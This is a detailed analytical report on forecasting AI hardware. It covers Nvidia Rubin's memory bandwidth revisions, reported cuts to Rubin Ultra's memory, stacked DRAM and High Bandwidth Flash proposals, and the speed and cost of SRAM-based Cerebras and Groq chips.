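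Rubin's higher power draw also offsets much of its bandwidth gain. At its maximum of 2,300 watts, Rubin has only 1.25 times the GB200's bandwidth per watt. Nvidia offers a second power setting of 1,800 watts, which would raise that to 1.6 times if the memory keeps its full speed.

In March 2025, a forecaster could know the direction and approximate date of the change more than a year ahead. The size was much less certain, since the highest figure is 1.7 times the lowest. At the growth rate of Nvidia's flagships, that gap equals about 20 months of progress. Rubin ended up ahead of the flagship trend, but with the original 13 TB/s it would have been behind.

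The preview details that held were mostly ones Nvidia settles when it designs the package, such as the number of dies and stacks. Pin speed depends on what three memory makers can produce in volume, and Nvidia could revise it even after delivering racks. A sensible forecast in early 2025 would have treated the number of pins as fixed and given a wide range for their speed. A range of 6 to 11 Gb/s would have put Rubin's bandwidth between 12 and 23 TB/s, which covers all four bandwidth figures.

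Nvidia even changed how it counted the GPUs in a rack. In 2025 it counted each logic die as a GPU and called the rack NVL144. Just before CES, according to Chu and colleagues, it went back to counting packages and to the name NVL72. The hardware was the same throughout, but someone tracking GPUs per rack would have recorded a doubling and then a halving.

### Measurements and projections

On its Rubin product page, Nvidia promises ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 rack, at a tenth of the cost per token, and training with a quarter of the GPUs. In the footnotes, it calls the training figure a projection and says the inference figures are subject to change.

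The first measurements came from CoreWeave in July 2026, and Nvidia's blog presented them as a tenfold gain per megawatt. They do not confirm the tenfold projection, which was for a different model and workload. The projection is for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, with prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000, while CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 with prompts of 8,000 and answers of 1,000. Even against the outdated Blackwell results that CoreWeave used, Ibarra and colleagues found a tenfold lead only near 150 tokens per second per user. The lead was under threefold at low speeds and about sixfold at 200 tokens per second.

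The gain per GPU is more useful for comparison with the specification sheet, and can be roughly estimated from the cost figures for Blackwell with up-to-date software. At up to 100 tokens per second per user, Rubin produces 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200 and costs 1.94 times as much per hour, so its output per GPU is about 2.9 times as high. That is between the increases in bandwidth (2.4 times) and 4-bit arithmetic (3.5 times). At 200 tokens per second per user, the same calculation gives nearly six times the GB200's output.

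These early numbers came from a pre-production Dell rack that CoreWeave ran with no network to other racks, and Ibarra and colleagues hadn't verified them themselves. They expected Rubin's lead to grow as its software matured, as Blackwell's did. They also thought that testing on DeepSeek R1 understated Rubin's lead, because its larger and faster memory should help more with models of several trillion parameters and with long conversations.

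In October, Nvidia cited much larger gains from two outside benchmarks, AgentX from SemiAnalysis and AgentPerf from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It told Wccftech that, on work by AI agents, Rubin delivered 30 times the performance per watt of the GB300 rack and 30 times as many tokens per dollar. According to Nvidia, the tests used production specifications, so the lower bandwidth figure doesn't affect them.

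A factor of 30 is far more than the hardware could supply at a speed both racks can easily reach. An accompanying Nvidia chart shows the cost advantage growing as each user gets faster service, so the 30 probably applies near the highest speed at which the GB300 can run the model. The figure may be accurate for a company that needs exactly that speed, but multiplying the world's inference capacity by 30 would be a mistake.

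The specification sheet provides a reasonable check on Nvidia's training projection, which assumes a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. With a quarter of the GPUs, each must do four times the work, but Rubin's dense 4-bit and 8-bit rates are 3.5 times the GB200's. The remaining 14% would have to come from using the chips more fully, which is plausible with a faster network. A developer who still trains mainly in 16-bit numbers could expect each GPU to do only about 1.6 times the work.

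### Rubin Ultra may have less memory than Rubin

At the same event in March 2025, Nvidia previewed Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027. Each package would have four logic dies and 16 stacks of HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4, totaling 1 TB of memory. That would have continued a steep rise in memory capacity, which doubled about every 1.6 years from 80 GB in the H100 to 288 GB in the B300. At that rate, a 2027 chip would have roughly 680 GB.

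In August 2026, The Information reported that Nvidia was testing at least three versions of Rubin Ultra, some with less memory than it had announced. The report cited three people with direct knowledge of the tests and gave a possible shortage of advanced memory as one reason. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* put the smallest version at 192 GB and said some versions went back to ordinary HBM4. Kwon (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, also reported a 256 GB version and gave a second reason, doubt about whether suppliers could make twelve-layer HBM4E stacks with good yields.

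Both sizes are below Rubin's 288 GB. Eight stacks of eight layers each hold 192 GB with 3 GB layers and 256 GB with 4 GB layers. Sixteen such stacks would hold twice as much, so besides having shorter stacks, the test versions probably have half as many as the package Nvidia previewed, and perhaps half as many logic dies. If so, the drop from 1 TB exaggerates the loss, since part of it comes from the smaller package. Rubin is a safer comparison because it also has eight stacks, and the fall from its capacity is still 11% to 33%.

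Later reports also described changes to the specification. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) described a move from twelve memory layers to eight in September. *Nvidia Rubin Ultra* (ctsd, 2026), a blog post by a German IT company, relayed an unconfirmed report that Nvidia would use its own memory format, with more bandwidth and less capacity than standard HBM4E.

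Nvidia had confirmed none of this by then. Publicly, it had only given the 2025 preview and said in July 2026 that its roadmap was intact. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that the July statement didn't address rumours that Kyber, the new rack meant for Rubin Ultra, had slipped from 2027 to 2028. TrendForce, in *Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux as Supply Tightens* (2026), counted four possible memory configurations and expected tests in the second half of 2026 to settle the choice.

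A smaller memory would hurt less than the lost capacity suggests, at least for fast services. At 100 tokens per second per user, with one token per step, each step lasts 10 milliseconds. Rubin can read at most 192 GB in that time, so the other 96 GB can only hold data that the current step doesn't need, such as the caches of users who have paused. At 40 tokens per second, the chip has time to read 480 GB per step, more than the 288 GB it holds, so capacity becomes the limit. Techniques that produce several tokens per step allow longer steps at a given speed, so capacity matters for faster services too.

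A more compact number format can also make up for some of the loss. Rubin can read weights stored at about 3.1 bits each, compared with about 4.3 for a common 4-bit format. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that switching from the 4-bit format to the smaller one shrinks Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from about 1,490 to 1,090 GB. The model's weights would then fit in six packages of 192 GB each, instead of filling six Rubin packages. Nobody had yet shown that the model would stay equally accurate.

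A forecaster who extrapolates capacity would miss this possibility, because an exponential trend can slow down but never falls. A random walk allows for a fall, but only by chance, and in this case the cause was visible in the memory supply a year ahead. For Rubin Ultra, a few separate scenarios are more useful than a curve. They should also allow for more GPUs when each one has less memory, since the HBM needed for two Rubins at 288 GB would be enough for three chips at 192 GB.

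## 3D stacking and stacked flash

Rubin gained bandwidth by using more pins and running them faster, but its memory still connects along the edges of the logic dies. Placing memory directly on top of the logic would remove the restriction of connecting only at the edges. Companies already sell processors with stacked dies, although the main AI accelerators among them still place their HBM beside the logic. Memory makers are also stacking flash, the storage used in solid-state drives, to fit far more data next to the processor.

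### Connections over the whole face

The tiny solder bumps inside HBM are usually 55 micrometres apart. At that spacing, a single row along a 33-millimetre edge has 600 contacts, while a grid over the face of a full-sized die has about 280,000. The practical gap is smaller, because edge connections are several rows deep and stacked dies need many contacts for power. Joining two full-sized dies along their long sides widens the gap, because it doubles the area but adds only 44% to the perimeter.

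Designers can also get more edge by cutting the logic into smaller pieces. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) proposes a processor made of many small chiplets, with 600 millimetres of edge for memory, compared with 60 on an H100 for the same area of logic. In the paper's simulations, it produced up to 18.6 times as many tokens as H100s drawing the same power. Nobody has built it, and it relies on a new kind of HBM with much less capacity.

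The same researchers measured four H100s running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for 32 users and found that decode used only 32% of peak bandwidth. Much of the rest was lost to delays in starting small programs and exchanging results between chips, which stacked memory wouldn't shorten.

### Stacked processors that companies have sold

In 2022 AMD began selling processors with an extra SRAM die bonded on top. In its Milan-X server chips, the extra dies tripled the largest cache from 256 to 768 megabytes. AMD promised 66% more throughput on a chip-design simulation, one of its target engineering workloads. Microsoft, which rents out servers with these chips, reported gains of up to 60% on such simulations and up to 80% on fluid dynamics. The promise was therefore about right for favourable workloads. A large language model would gain little, because 768 megabytes is about 1% of a 70-gigabyte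 model.

Heat affected even this modest form of stacking. AMD put the cache die over the cooler parts of the processor, and the first desktop version had a top clock speed of 4.5 GHz, compared with 4.7 GHz for the ordinary chip. In 2024 AMD moved the cache underneath the cores, so their heat no longer had to cross it, and raised the clock speed.

AMD's MI300X, an AI accelerator from December 2023, has eight compute dies on top of four larger dies that hold cache and connections. Its 5.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth is 1.6 times the H100's, but the gain comes from having eight HBM stacks instead of five. At the growth rate of Nvidia's top chips, the MI300X was less than a year ahead of trend.

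AMD promised that its MI300X would run Llama 2 70B 1.4 times as fast as Nvidia's H100. But in AMD's first MLPerf submission, in August 2024, eight MI300Xs only roughly matched eight H100s on that model. Nvidia had been tuning its software for longer, so the result probably understates what AMD's hardware can do. It is still a fair measure of the performance a buyer could get eight months after the chip's launch.

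Intel's Ponte Vecchio was much more ambitious, with 47 active dies made with five manufacturing processes. If each die had a 99% chance of being attached successfully, only 62% of the packages would work. Intel announced the chip in 2019 for Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory that was due in 2021. Problems with its own 7-nanometre process forced Intel to have TSMC make the compute dies, and Aurora received its last processors in June 2023.

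Intel had promised a peak of more than 2 exaFLOP/s (2 million TFLOP/s) for Aurora. In May 2024 the machine reached 1.01 exaFLOP/s on Linpack, the standard supercomputer test, using 87% of its nodes. That was about half its theoretical peak, compared with about 70% for Frontier, an older machine with AMD chips. Aurora's delay seems to have come mainly from the transistors rather than the stacking, but a problem with any one manufacturing process can delay a package that combines so many.

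### Memory on logic

The least disruptive way to bring memory and logic together is to put some of the arithmetic into the base die at the bottom of each HBM stack. Ma and Patterson expect this to leave bandwidth unchanged and cut power by a factor of two to three, because the data travels a shorter distance. The saving probably doesn't apply to all the energy of a memory read. Adiletta and colleagues attribute 74% of HBM's energy to moving data inside the stack, and the data would still have to move through the stack to reach the base die.

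Memory interfaces take up 30% to 40% of the power budget in accelerators such as the H100 and MI300X, according to Adiletta and colleagues. Even if all of that power fell by a factor of two to three, total power would fall by only 15% to 27%. That would help a company short of electricity, but it is well within the normal improvement between accelerator generations.

A more radical design builds small processors into the DRAM dies themselves. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt, compared with two to five times for logic on a separate die nearby. They still prefer the separate die. A processor inside the DRAM can reach only its own bank of 32 to 64 megabytes, so software would have to cut a model into thousands of small pieces that rarely interact, whereas a separate die can work with pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes. Logic built in a DRAM factory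 is also slower and uses more power.

Custom 3D memory would replace HBM's interface with a wider and denser one, which raises bandwidth and saves power, but the memory and the logic have to match. Ma and Patterson think the industry may need a common standard for the connection, since otherwise each memory product would fit only one company's processor.

Putting ordinary HBM on top of a GPU looks much less promising. Long and colleagues found the 3.1 TB/s limit in their hot scenario by assuming that the logic gives off heat evenly. With a more realistic pattern, the logic reached 116 °C at that bandwidth, above its 105 °C limit. A cooling plate shaped to touch every part of the package raised the bandwidth to 7.3 TB/s. Putting the logic on top of the HBM avoided the heat problem and reached 13.2 TB/s. HBM beside the logic still had more bandwidth than either, at 14.9 TB/s.

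These results depend on how much power the logic draws. Adiletta and colleagues measured H100s drawing 90% of their rated power during prefill but only 34% during decode. Operators already run the two phases on separate GPUs, so a company could build a decode chip with less logic and a much smaller heat problem. The first accelerator with memory stacked on its logic may well be a specialised decode chip, in which case its bandwidth would be a poor guide to training capacity.

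### Upright DRAM

In November 2026 Long and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, modelled another way to avoid the heat problem. In their design, DRAM dies stand on edge on the logic die, like books on a shelf, and coolant flows through the gaps. Each DRAM die has its own connections along its bottom edge, so adding dies increases both capacity and bandwidth. The modelled processor has 108 DRAM dies on one logic die.

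At a contact spacing that engineers have already demonstrated, this processor would get 2.6 TB/s, compared with 8.9 TB/s for HBM beside the same logic. At a projected spacing of 20 micrometres, it would get 45.2 TB/s, compared with 14.9 TB/s for HBM.

The ranking reverses because all of a die's connections run through one thin edge. Three rows of contacts spaced 20 micrometres apart along that 22-millimetre edge give it 3,300 contacts. Power and ground take up 1,934 of them, and only 654 carry data. At 55 micrometres, the same three rows would have 1,200 contacts, fewer than the projected design needs for power and ground alone. HBM depends much less on this spacing because its contacts cover the whole underside of the stack.

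The projected case also includes newer HBM and other improvements, so the HBM figure rises too. But the researchers say the coarse contacts currently limit the upright design, so the contact spacing explains most of the reversal.

With finer contacts, voltage drop also limits bandwidth. The voltage falls as current travels up through the thin copper in each die, and the drop reaches the allowed 5% when a die delivers 418 gigabytes per second, although its data contacts could carry 654. The lead over HBM therefore also depends on the copper.

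| Case | Upright DRAM (TB/s) | HBM beside logic (TB/s) | Upright design's output relative to HBM, at 83 tokens per second per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrated contacts | 2.6 | 8.9 | 0.2 (only the smallest model reaches this speed) |
| Projected technology | 45.2 | 14.9 | 2.1–2.4 |
| Projected, copper with twice the resistance | 24.3 | 14.9 | 1.4–1.8 |
| Projected, copper with 3.3 times the resistance | 14.8 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
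| Projected, HBM pins at 12 Gb/s | 45.2 | 22.4 | 1.4–1.7 |

For a fixed number of users, tripling the bandwidth made each token only 1.06 to 1.89 times faster, because the arithmetic and the host computer's delays stayed the same. The upright design draws 2.25 kilowatts at full bandwidth, nearly twice as much as the HBM design. Two ordinary packages would together draw about the same power and serve about as many users. Long and colleagues estimate that the upright design would produce 0.9 to 1.2 times their output, assuming the two packages could exchange data without overhead. A data centre limited by power would therefore gain little capacity from the upright design, though it would need fewer logic dies.

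Whether 45.2 TB/s would count as a jump depends on when it arrives. If bandwidth doubled every 2.68 years from Rubin's 19.2 TB/s, Nvidia's top chips would reach 45.2 TB/s around the beginning of 2030. Rubin has two logic dies and the upright design has one, so a fairer comparison might be a package with two upright processors and about 90 TB/s. The trend reaches that bandwidth in 2032. If engineers needed until 2032 to make the contacts reliably, the new memory would only keep bandwidth on trend.

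### High Bandwidth Flash

High Bandwidth Flash (HBF) is a proposal by the storage company Sandisk, now joined by SK Hynix, to stack flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM. Flash is much denser than DRAM, and Ma and Patterson note that its capacity still doubles every three years while DRAM's growth is slowing. They give these approximate figures for one stack of HBF and one of HBM.

| Per stack | HBF | HBM4 |
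| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity (GB) | 512 | 48 |
| Read bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Power (watts) | under 80 | 40 |
| Delay before data arrives (nanoseconds) | thousands | 10–100 |
| Smallest read (bytes) | 4,096 | 32 |
| Rewriting | limited | practically unlimited |

Patterson has a stake in the technology's success, since Sandisk appointed him to its HBF advisory board (Sandisk, 2025). But this table clearly shows the main drawbacks.

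Because flash wears out when rewritten, HBF suits data that rarely changes, such as a finished model's weights. Ma and Patterson also suggest reference collections, such as the web pages behind a search tool or a large body of code. They rule out key-value caches that change with every token. Sandisk is more optimistic and lists large key-value caches among HBF's uses, according to StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die*. The two views are compatible when many users share a cache that nobody changes, such as one for a long document, but an ordinary conversation adds to its cache at every step.

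Software and hardware can partly solve the problem of slow reads. To keep data arriving at 1.6 TB/s with a delay of 5 microseconds, a processor must have about 8 megabytes of requests under way for each stack, or around 2,000 reads at once. *FOREST* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay at about 20 microseconds, which would raise the requirement to 32 megabytes. HBM, with a delay of about 100 nanoseconds, requires only 0.16 megabytes.

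The size of each read causes more trouble. GPUs multiply matrices in small rectangular tiles, and one row of a typical tile fills 128 bytes, so a 4,096-byte read fetches 32 times as much data as the row needs. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *TileLens*, simulated a GPU with both HBM and HBF and found that this waste could make one operation 11.2 times slower. They brought the system to within 10% of the speed of one with only HBM by storing the weights so that each read returns a compact square of the matrix, and by requesting data early. They kept the key-value cache in HBM throughout.

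Even with perfect software, HBF increases how large a model can fit more than how fast it runs. Kimi K3 fills about 1,490 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, so three HBF stacks could hold it, while it would take 32 HBM4 stacks of 48 gigabytes each. But reading the whole model from three HBF stacks would take 0.3 seconds. Reading it from a package with eight would still take 0.11 seconds, which gives each user about nine tokens per second if the batch uses every expert. If only a few users shared the package, each would get faster service because each step would use only some of the experts.

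Sandisk's internal tests also showed a larger gain in capacity than in output. One GPU with HBF could hold a model that needed eight GPUs with HBM, but it took four GPUs with HBF to match the output of those eight. StorageReview points out that these are a vendor's figures for unreleased hardware, and that Sandisk's chart has no numbers on its axis.

HBF could produce a jump in memory capacity. If a package like Rubin's replaced four of its eight 36-gigabyte HBM stacks with HBF in 2028, its memory would grow from 288 to about 2,190 gigabytes. From the H100 to the B300, capacity doubled every 1.6 years. At that rate, the same increase would take 4.7 years, so the package would be 2.7 years ahead of trend. Bandwidth would barely change, and training would gain little because it constantly rewrites the weights.

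Sandisk's schedule for HBF has already slipped. In August 2025 it planned to deliver the first memory samples in the second half of 2026 and expected samples of AI devices with HBF in early 2027. A year later it had only finished designing the first die and sent it for manufacture. On an earnings call at the end of October 2026, it expected the first customer samples in 2027, according to 赵 in *闪迪电话会* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026) relayed bank analysts' forecasts of mass production in 2028. Sandisk still has to test the die, make enough working ones, stack them 8 or 16 high and qualify the result with customers, so a further delay wouldn't be surprising.

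### Public signs of a transition

A published standard is a useful early sign of adoption, but a weak one by itself. Sandisk and SK Hynix released the first HBF specification in August 2026, covering the connection to the processor, packaging, reliability and software (Sandisk, 2026). The first HBM standard came two and a half years before Nvidia's P100. The same interval would put HBF in a major accelerator in early 2029, close to what the analysts' date implies. But no large GPU maker adopted the Hybrid Memory Cube, which also had a published specification.

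No large GPU maker has committed to HBF yet either. Tom's Hardware's *New HBF spec outlines tech that can give GPUs terabytes* (2026) reported that Google and the chip designer Tenstorrent had joined the effort, while Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had expressed no interest. Google designs its own TPUs, so it could adopt HBF without waiting for Nvidia. The specification allows bandwidths from 0.4 to 3 TB/s, so a forecaster needs to know which grade a customer orders.

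The detail to look for in a test chip is the one that limits the design. For upright DRAM, that is the spacing of the contacts on a die's edge. Long and colleagues cite a first demonstration in 2026 of an upright block joined by edge contacts. Their projected processor needs 129,600 signal contacts across 108 dies, so one working block with contacts 20 micrometres apart would show that the spacing is possible, but not that a factory could make such processors cheaply. For HBM on logic, the most informative figure would be the bandwidth a chip sustains at full power without overheating.

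Equipment orders come closer to production, because manufacturers have to install machines before they can make anything in volume. TechInsights expects further gains in HBM to depend on techniques such as hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads without solder (*AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout*, 2026). The Dutch company Besi makes machines for this and publishes its total orders every quarter. A rise in orders could come from AMD's caches, taller HBM stacks or memory on logic, all of which can use hybrid bonding. It would be stronger evidence if a memory maker and a logic manufacturer placed orders together.

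Foundries, which make chips for other companies, publish the contact spacings they plan to offer and when. These roadmaps give a rough earliest date for a design that needs finer contacts. Agreements between foundries and memory makers are also informative. In April 2024 SK Hynix announced that it would work with TSMC on base dies for HBM4. A die must be made in a logic process to do much arithmetic, but using that process also helps ordinary HBM run faster, so the agreement alone doesn't show that anyone plans to compute in the base die.

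A named product with a date is the strongest sign of a coming change. Nvidia committed to stacked memory for Pascal two years before the P100 arrived, and kept to that schedule. In March 2025 it named Feynman as its GPU family for 2028 but described the memory only as "next-gen HBM". That could mean faster stacks beside the logic, custom base dies, or memory on top of the logic, which would affect bandwidth very differently. The number of dies and their positions in the package would help a forecaster more than an early bandwidth figure, because Nvidia changed that figure often for Rubin.

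## Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Stacking brings memory closer to the logic. Two American companies, Cerebras and Groq, put the memory on the logic die itself, as SRAM, instead of using HBM. SRAM takes up so much space that both companies need a lot of silicon for each copy of a model. Cerebras turns a whole wafer into one chip, while Groq spreads the model over dozens or hundreds of small chips.

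### One wafer or hundreds of chips

Cerebras's Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3) is a square of silicon 21.5 centimetres on each side and has 57 times the area of the H100's logic die. The lithography machine prints it as 84 identical fields, each within the reticle limit. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) explain in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that Cerebras runs wires across the strips between the fields, where other manufacturers cut the wafer apart.

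At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the rate in the earlier yield example, a chip this large would have 46 defects on average. Cerebras therefore builds 970,000 tiny cores, uses 900,000 of them, and changes the upper wiring for each batch of wafers to route around faulty cores. This makes nearly every wafer usable.

Half of the wafer's area is SRAM, which holds 44 GB and delivers 21,000 terabytes per second (TB/s). An H100 has 80 GB of memory and delivers 3.35 TB/s, so the wafer has just over half the memory and about 6,000 times the bandwidth.

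Groq calls its chip a language processing unit (LPU), and Nvidia now sells the latest version, Groq 3. Nvidia lists 500 MB of SRAM and 150 TB/s of memory bandwidth for each LPU. A rack called LPX holds 256 of them, for a total of 128 GB and about 40 PB/s.

Groq splits each layer of a model over many LPUs, which then have to exchange partial results many times per token. Peddie, in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, gives the time for one exchange as

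transfer time = A + N/B

where A is the fixed delay before the first bit arrives, N is the amount of data and B is the bandwidth of the link. With only a few users, N is tiny and A makes up most of the time. Groq's compiler reduces A by planning every calculation and transfer to the exact clock cycle before the program starts, so the chips never have to negotiate over who sends what.

### Why 6,000 times the bandwidth doesn't give 6,000 times the output

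The WSE-3 reaches its arithmetic limit long before its bandwidth limit. Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOP/s, but Xie and colleagues point out that this assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations, and the dense rate, with no operations skipped, is 15.6 PFLOP/s. Dividing the dense rate by the chip's memory bandwidth gives a machine balance of 0.74 operations per byte, compared with about 295 for the H100.

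Single-user decode with one-byte weights takes only two operations per byte of weights, but even that makes the WSE-3 compute-bound. At its peak arithmetic rate, the WSE-3 could decode about 2,300 times as fast as an H100 if the model fitted on both. Adding users shrinks this lead, because the H100 has idle arithmetic units to use and the WSE-3 doesn't. Once both chips are compute-bound, the WSE-3 does only 16 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the H100, with 57 times the silicon.

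Real systems lose far more to delays. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis measured an LPX system running Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that uses all of its 31 billion parameters for every token. According to NVIDIA, the system produced 3,431 tokens per second with a 100,000-token prompt, or one token every 291 microseconds. At one byte per weight, a full rack could read the whole model in less than a microsecond. The rest of the time must go mostly to exchanges between chips and to steps that wait for earlier ones. This fits the result with a 10,000-token prompt, where the speed was almost the same, 3,382 tokens per second, although the system had a much smaller key-value cache to read. Doubling the memory bandwidth of such a machine would therefore barely increase its speed.

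### A model with a trillion weights

At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills 1,000 GB.

| Chip | Memory per chip (GB) | Chips needed for the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 | 2,000 (eight racks) |
| WSE-3 | 44 | 23 |
| H100 | 80 | 13 |
| Rubin | 288 | 4 |

The 23 wafers would draw 575 kilowatts, about 60 times as much as the four Rubins. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one Cerebras system cost $450,000, so the parts for all 23 would cost over $10 million.

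It would also have only 12 GB left for key-value caches. One 128,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B needs 42.9 GB, nearly all the memory on a wafer. Newer models compress their caches, but AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, tend to have very long prompts. In a sample of about 432,000 requests from coding agents, Xie and colleagues found a median prompt length of roughly 96,000 tokens.

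Connecting the wafers is difficult too. Each has only 150 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to the outside, a sixth of what NVLink gives a Blackwell GPU. Because the 84 printed fields have to be identical, Cerebras can't add link circuits at the wafer's edge without repeating them in every field, and most would be useless because they'd be in the middle.

Cerebras therefore gives each wafer a few layers of the model, and each wafer passes a small intermediate result to the next. With only one user, each token goes through the 23 wafers in turn, so 22 of them are idle at any moment. To keep them all busy, the operator needs at least 23 batches in progress, each with its own caches in the scarce SRAM. Using the wafers fully for a large model thus requires many simultaneous users, even though the machine's advantage is greatest with few.

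Xie and colleagues calculate that a buyer could get five GB300 racks for the price of 24 Cerebras systems. The racks would have about 100 terabytes of HBM, while the Cerebras systems would have roughly one terabyte of SRAM.

Smaller transistors won't fix the shortage of on-chip memory. The memory on Cerebras's wafer grew only from 40 to 44 GB when the company moved from TSMC's 7-nanometre process to the 5-nanometre one, and SRAM cells in the common version of the 3-nanometre process are no smaller than those in the 5-nanometre process. Cerebras's next system, the CS-4, runs the same wafer faster. Stacking memory on the chip could add capacity. Nvidia plans to bond extra SRAM onto a later Groq chip, and Cerebras has shown a concept for bonding a wafer of DRAM onto its own, though Xie and colleagues doubt that Cerebras's approach will be ready soon.

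### Measured speed and price

The best comparisons come from services that run the same model on different hardware. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* tested OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model as served by 15 companies in autumn 2026. Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova run it on chips they designed, while the last three companies in this table are cloud providers that rely mainly on GPUs.

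| Service | Minutes per task | Price per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cerebras | 0.9 | $0.76 |
| SambaNova | 3.0 | $0.49 |
| Groq | 3.5 | $0.32 |
| Microsoft Azure | 3.8 | $0.35 |
| Crusoe | 4.8 | $0.12 |
| CoreWeave | 10.5 | $0.07 |

Cerebras was about four times as fast as Azure for 2.2 times the price, and about five times as fast as Crusoe for six times the price. These prices include whatever profit or loss each company makes.

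Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* put Cerebras at 1,851 tokens per second in August 2026 and Azure at 305. A year earlier, Cerebras had promised around 3,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025).

The chips differ less in speed than the services that run on them. In April, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed Cerebras at 1,652 tokens per second and two companies without chips of their own, Eigen AI and Fireworks, at 681 and 615. Both were faster than Groq, which was still using its older chips. By August, Fireworks had dropped to 125. Its hardware can hardly have become five times slower, so the company had probably started serving more users on each machine.

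GPU operators have a good reason to serve each user slowly, because it lowers the cost per token. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* gives a B200's cost per million tokens, counting both input and output, as 1.1 cents at 50 tokens per second per user and 8 cents at 330. GPUs can also serve much larger models at a fair speed. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reports that B300 GPUs serve Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, at 200 tokens per second per user for about 31 cents per million tokens. In a 4-bit format, that model would fill the on-chip memory of 34 wafers or 12 LPX racks.

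The LPX result on Gemma is the most dramatic but the hardest to compare with the others. Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026) gives Cerebras 882 tokens per second in the same test, about a quarter of LPX's speed. Artificial Analysis lists Modular at 296. Modular's service used Nvidia's 4-bit format, so it presumably ran on Nvidia GPUs. But StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that Nvidia's system was private and not yet released, while its rivals were live public services. Nvidia also hadn't given a price.

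### Speed jumped and total capacity didn't

A forecaster needs a trend in speed per user to express Cerebras's lead in years, but measurements don't go back far enough to establish one. Erdil's cube-root rule offers a rough substitute. If the bandwidth of Nvidia's top chips doubles every 2.68 years, the rule implies that the highest speed a GPU system can give one user doubles about every eight years. Cerebras's 2.4-fold lead over the fastest GPU-based service in April 2026 would then equal about ten years of progress, enough to meet AI Impacts' threshold. But the rule leaves out software, which has improved GPU speeds much faster than this rate. If speed per user actually doubled every two years, the lead would be about two and a half years.

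There is no such jump in total output. Per watt, the WSE-3 does less than half as much dense 16-bit arithmetic as the H100, a chip from 2022. An operator who wants the most tokens per megawatt and doesn't mind serving them slowly is better off with GPUs.

Few of these machines are in use so far. Cerebras had revenue of $211 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). That is about 0.2% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, which was $115.8 billion. Even Cerebras's largest contract, OpenAI's agreement to buy 750 megawatts of capacity by 2028, would add little memory. That is enough power for at most 30,000 wafers, which together would hold as much data as the HBM in 64 Rubin racks.

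### Did language models outgrow SRAM?

Ma and Patterson consider chips that rely only on SRAM "insufficient" for language models. They say the idea was plausible when Cerebras and Groq started about a decade ago, but the models soon outgrew the memory and both companies had to add external DRAM. Their account is consistent with the hardware, since an LPX rack has 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory, nearly 100 times its SRAM, and each Cerebras system comes with a server that has 6 terabytes for key-value caches. As of May 2026, the largest model in full production on Cerebras's public service was gpt-oss-120b.

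But large buyers have since decided the chips are worth having. OpenAI signed its contract in December 2025, with an option to expand it to 2 gigawatts. In the same month, Nvidia paid $20 billion for a licence to Groq's technology and for its core team, according to TrendForce's *Inference Economy Arrives* (2026). Amazon is pairing the WSE-3 with its own Trainium 3 chips, according to daily.dev. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reported a deal with Microsoft in November.

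OpenAI's contract is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants that could give it up to 12% of the company. OpenAI's first model on Cerebras hardware, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, ran at up to 2,000 tokens per second but was less than a tenth the size of the full GPT-5.3-Codex. Xie and colleagues expected a model with over a trillion parameters and a very long context to run at under 1,000 tokens per second. Hart (2026) reports in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* that Cerebras hardware now also runs an ultrafast tier of GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model.

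Nvidia partly concedes the sceptics' point by selling its SRAM-based LPX as an addition to the Rubin rack. In one arrangement, Rubin GPUs keep the key-value caches in HBM and compute attention, while the LPUs hold the weights of the feed-forward layers, which include a model's experts. jianyuh (2026) argues in *Nvidia Inference* that this split makes sense because larger batches help the feed-forward layers but hardly help attention. The split also means the LPUs don't have to store the caches, which grow with each conversation. A trillion-parameter model still needs several LPX racks.

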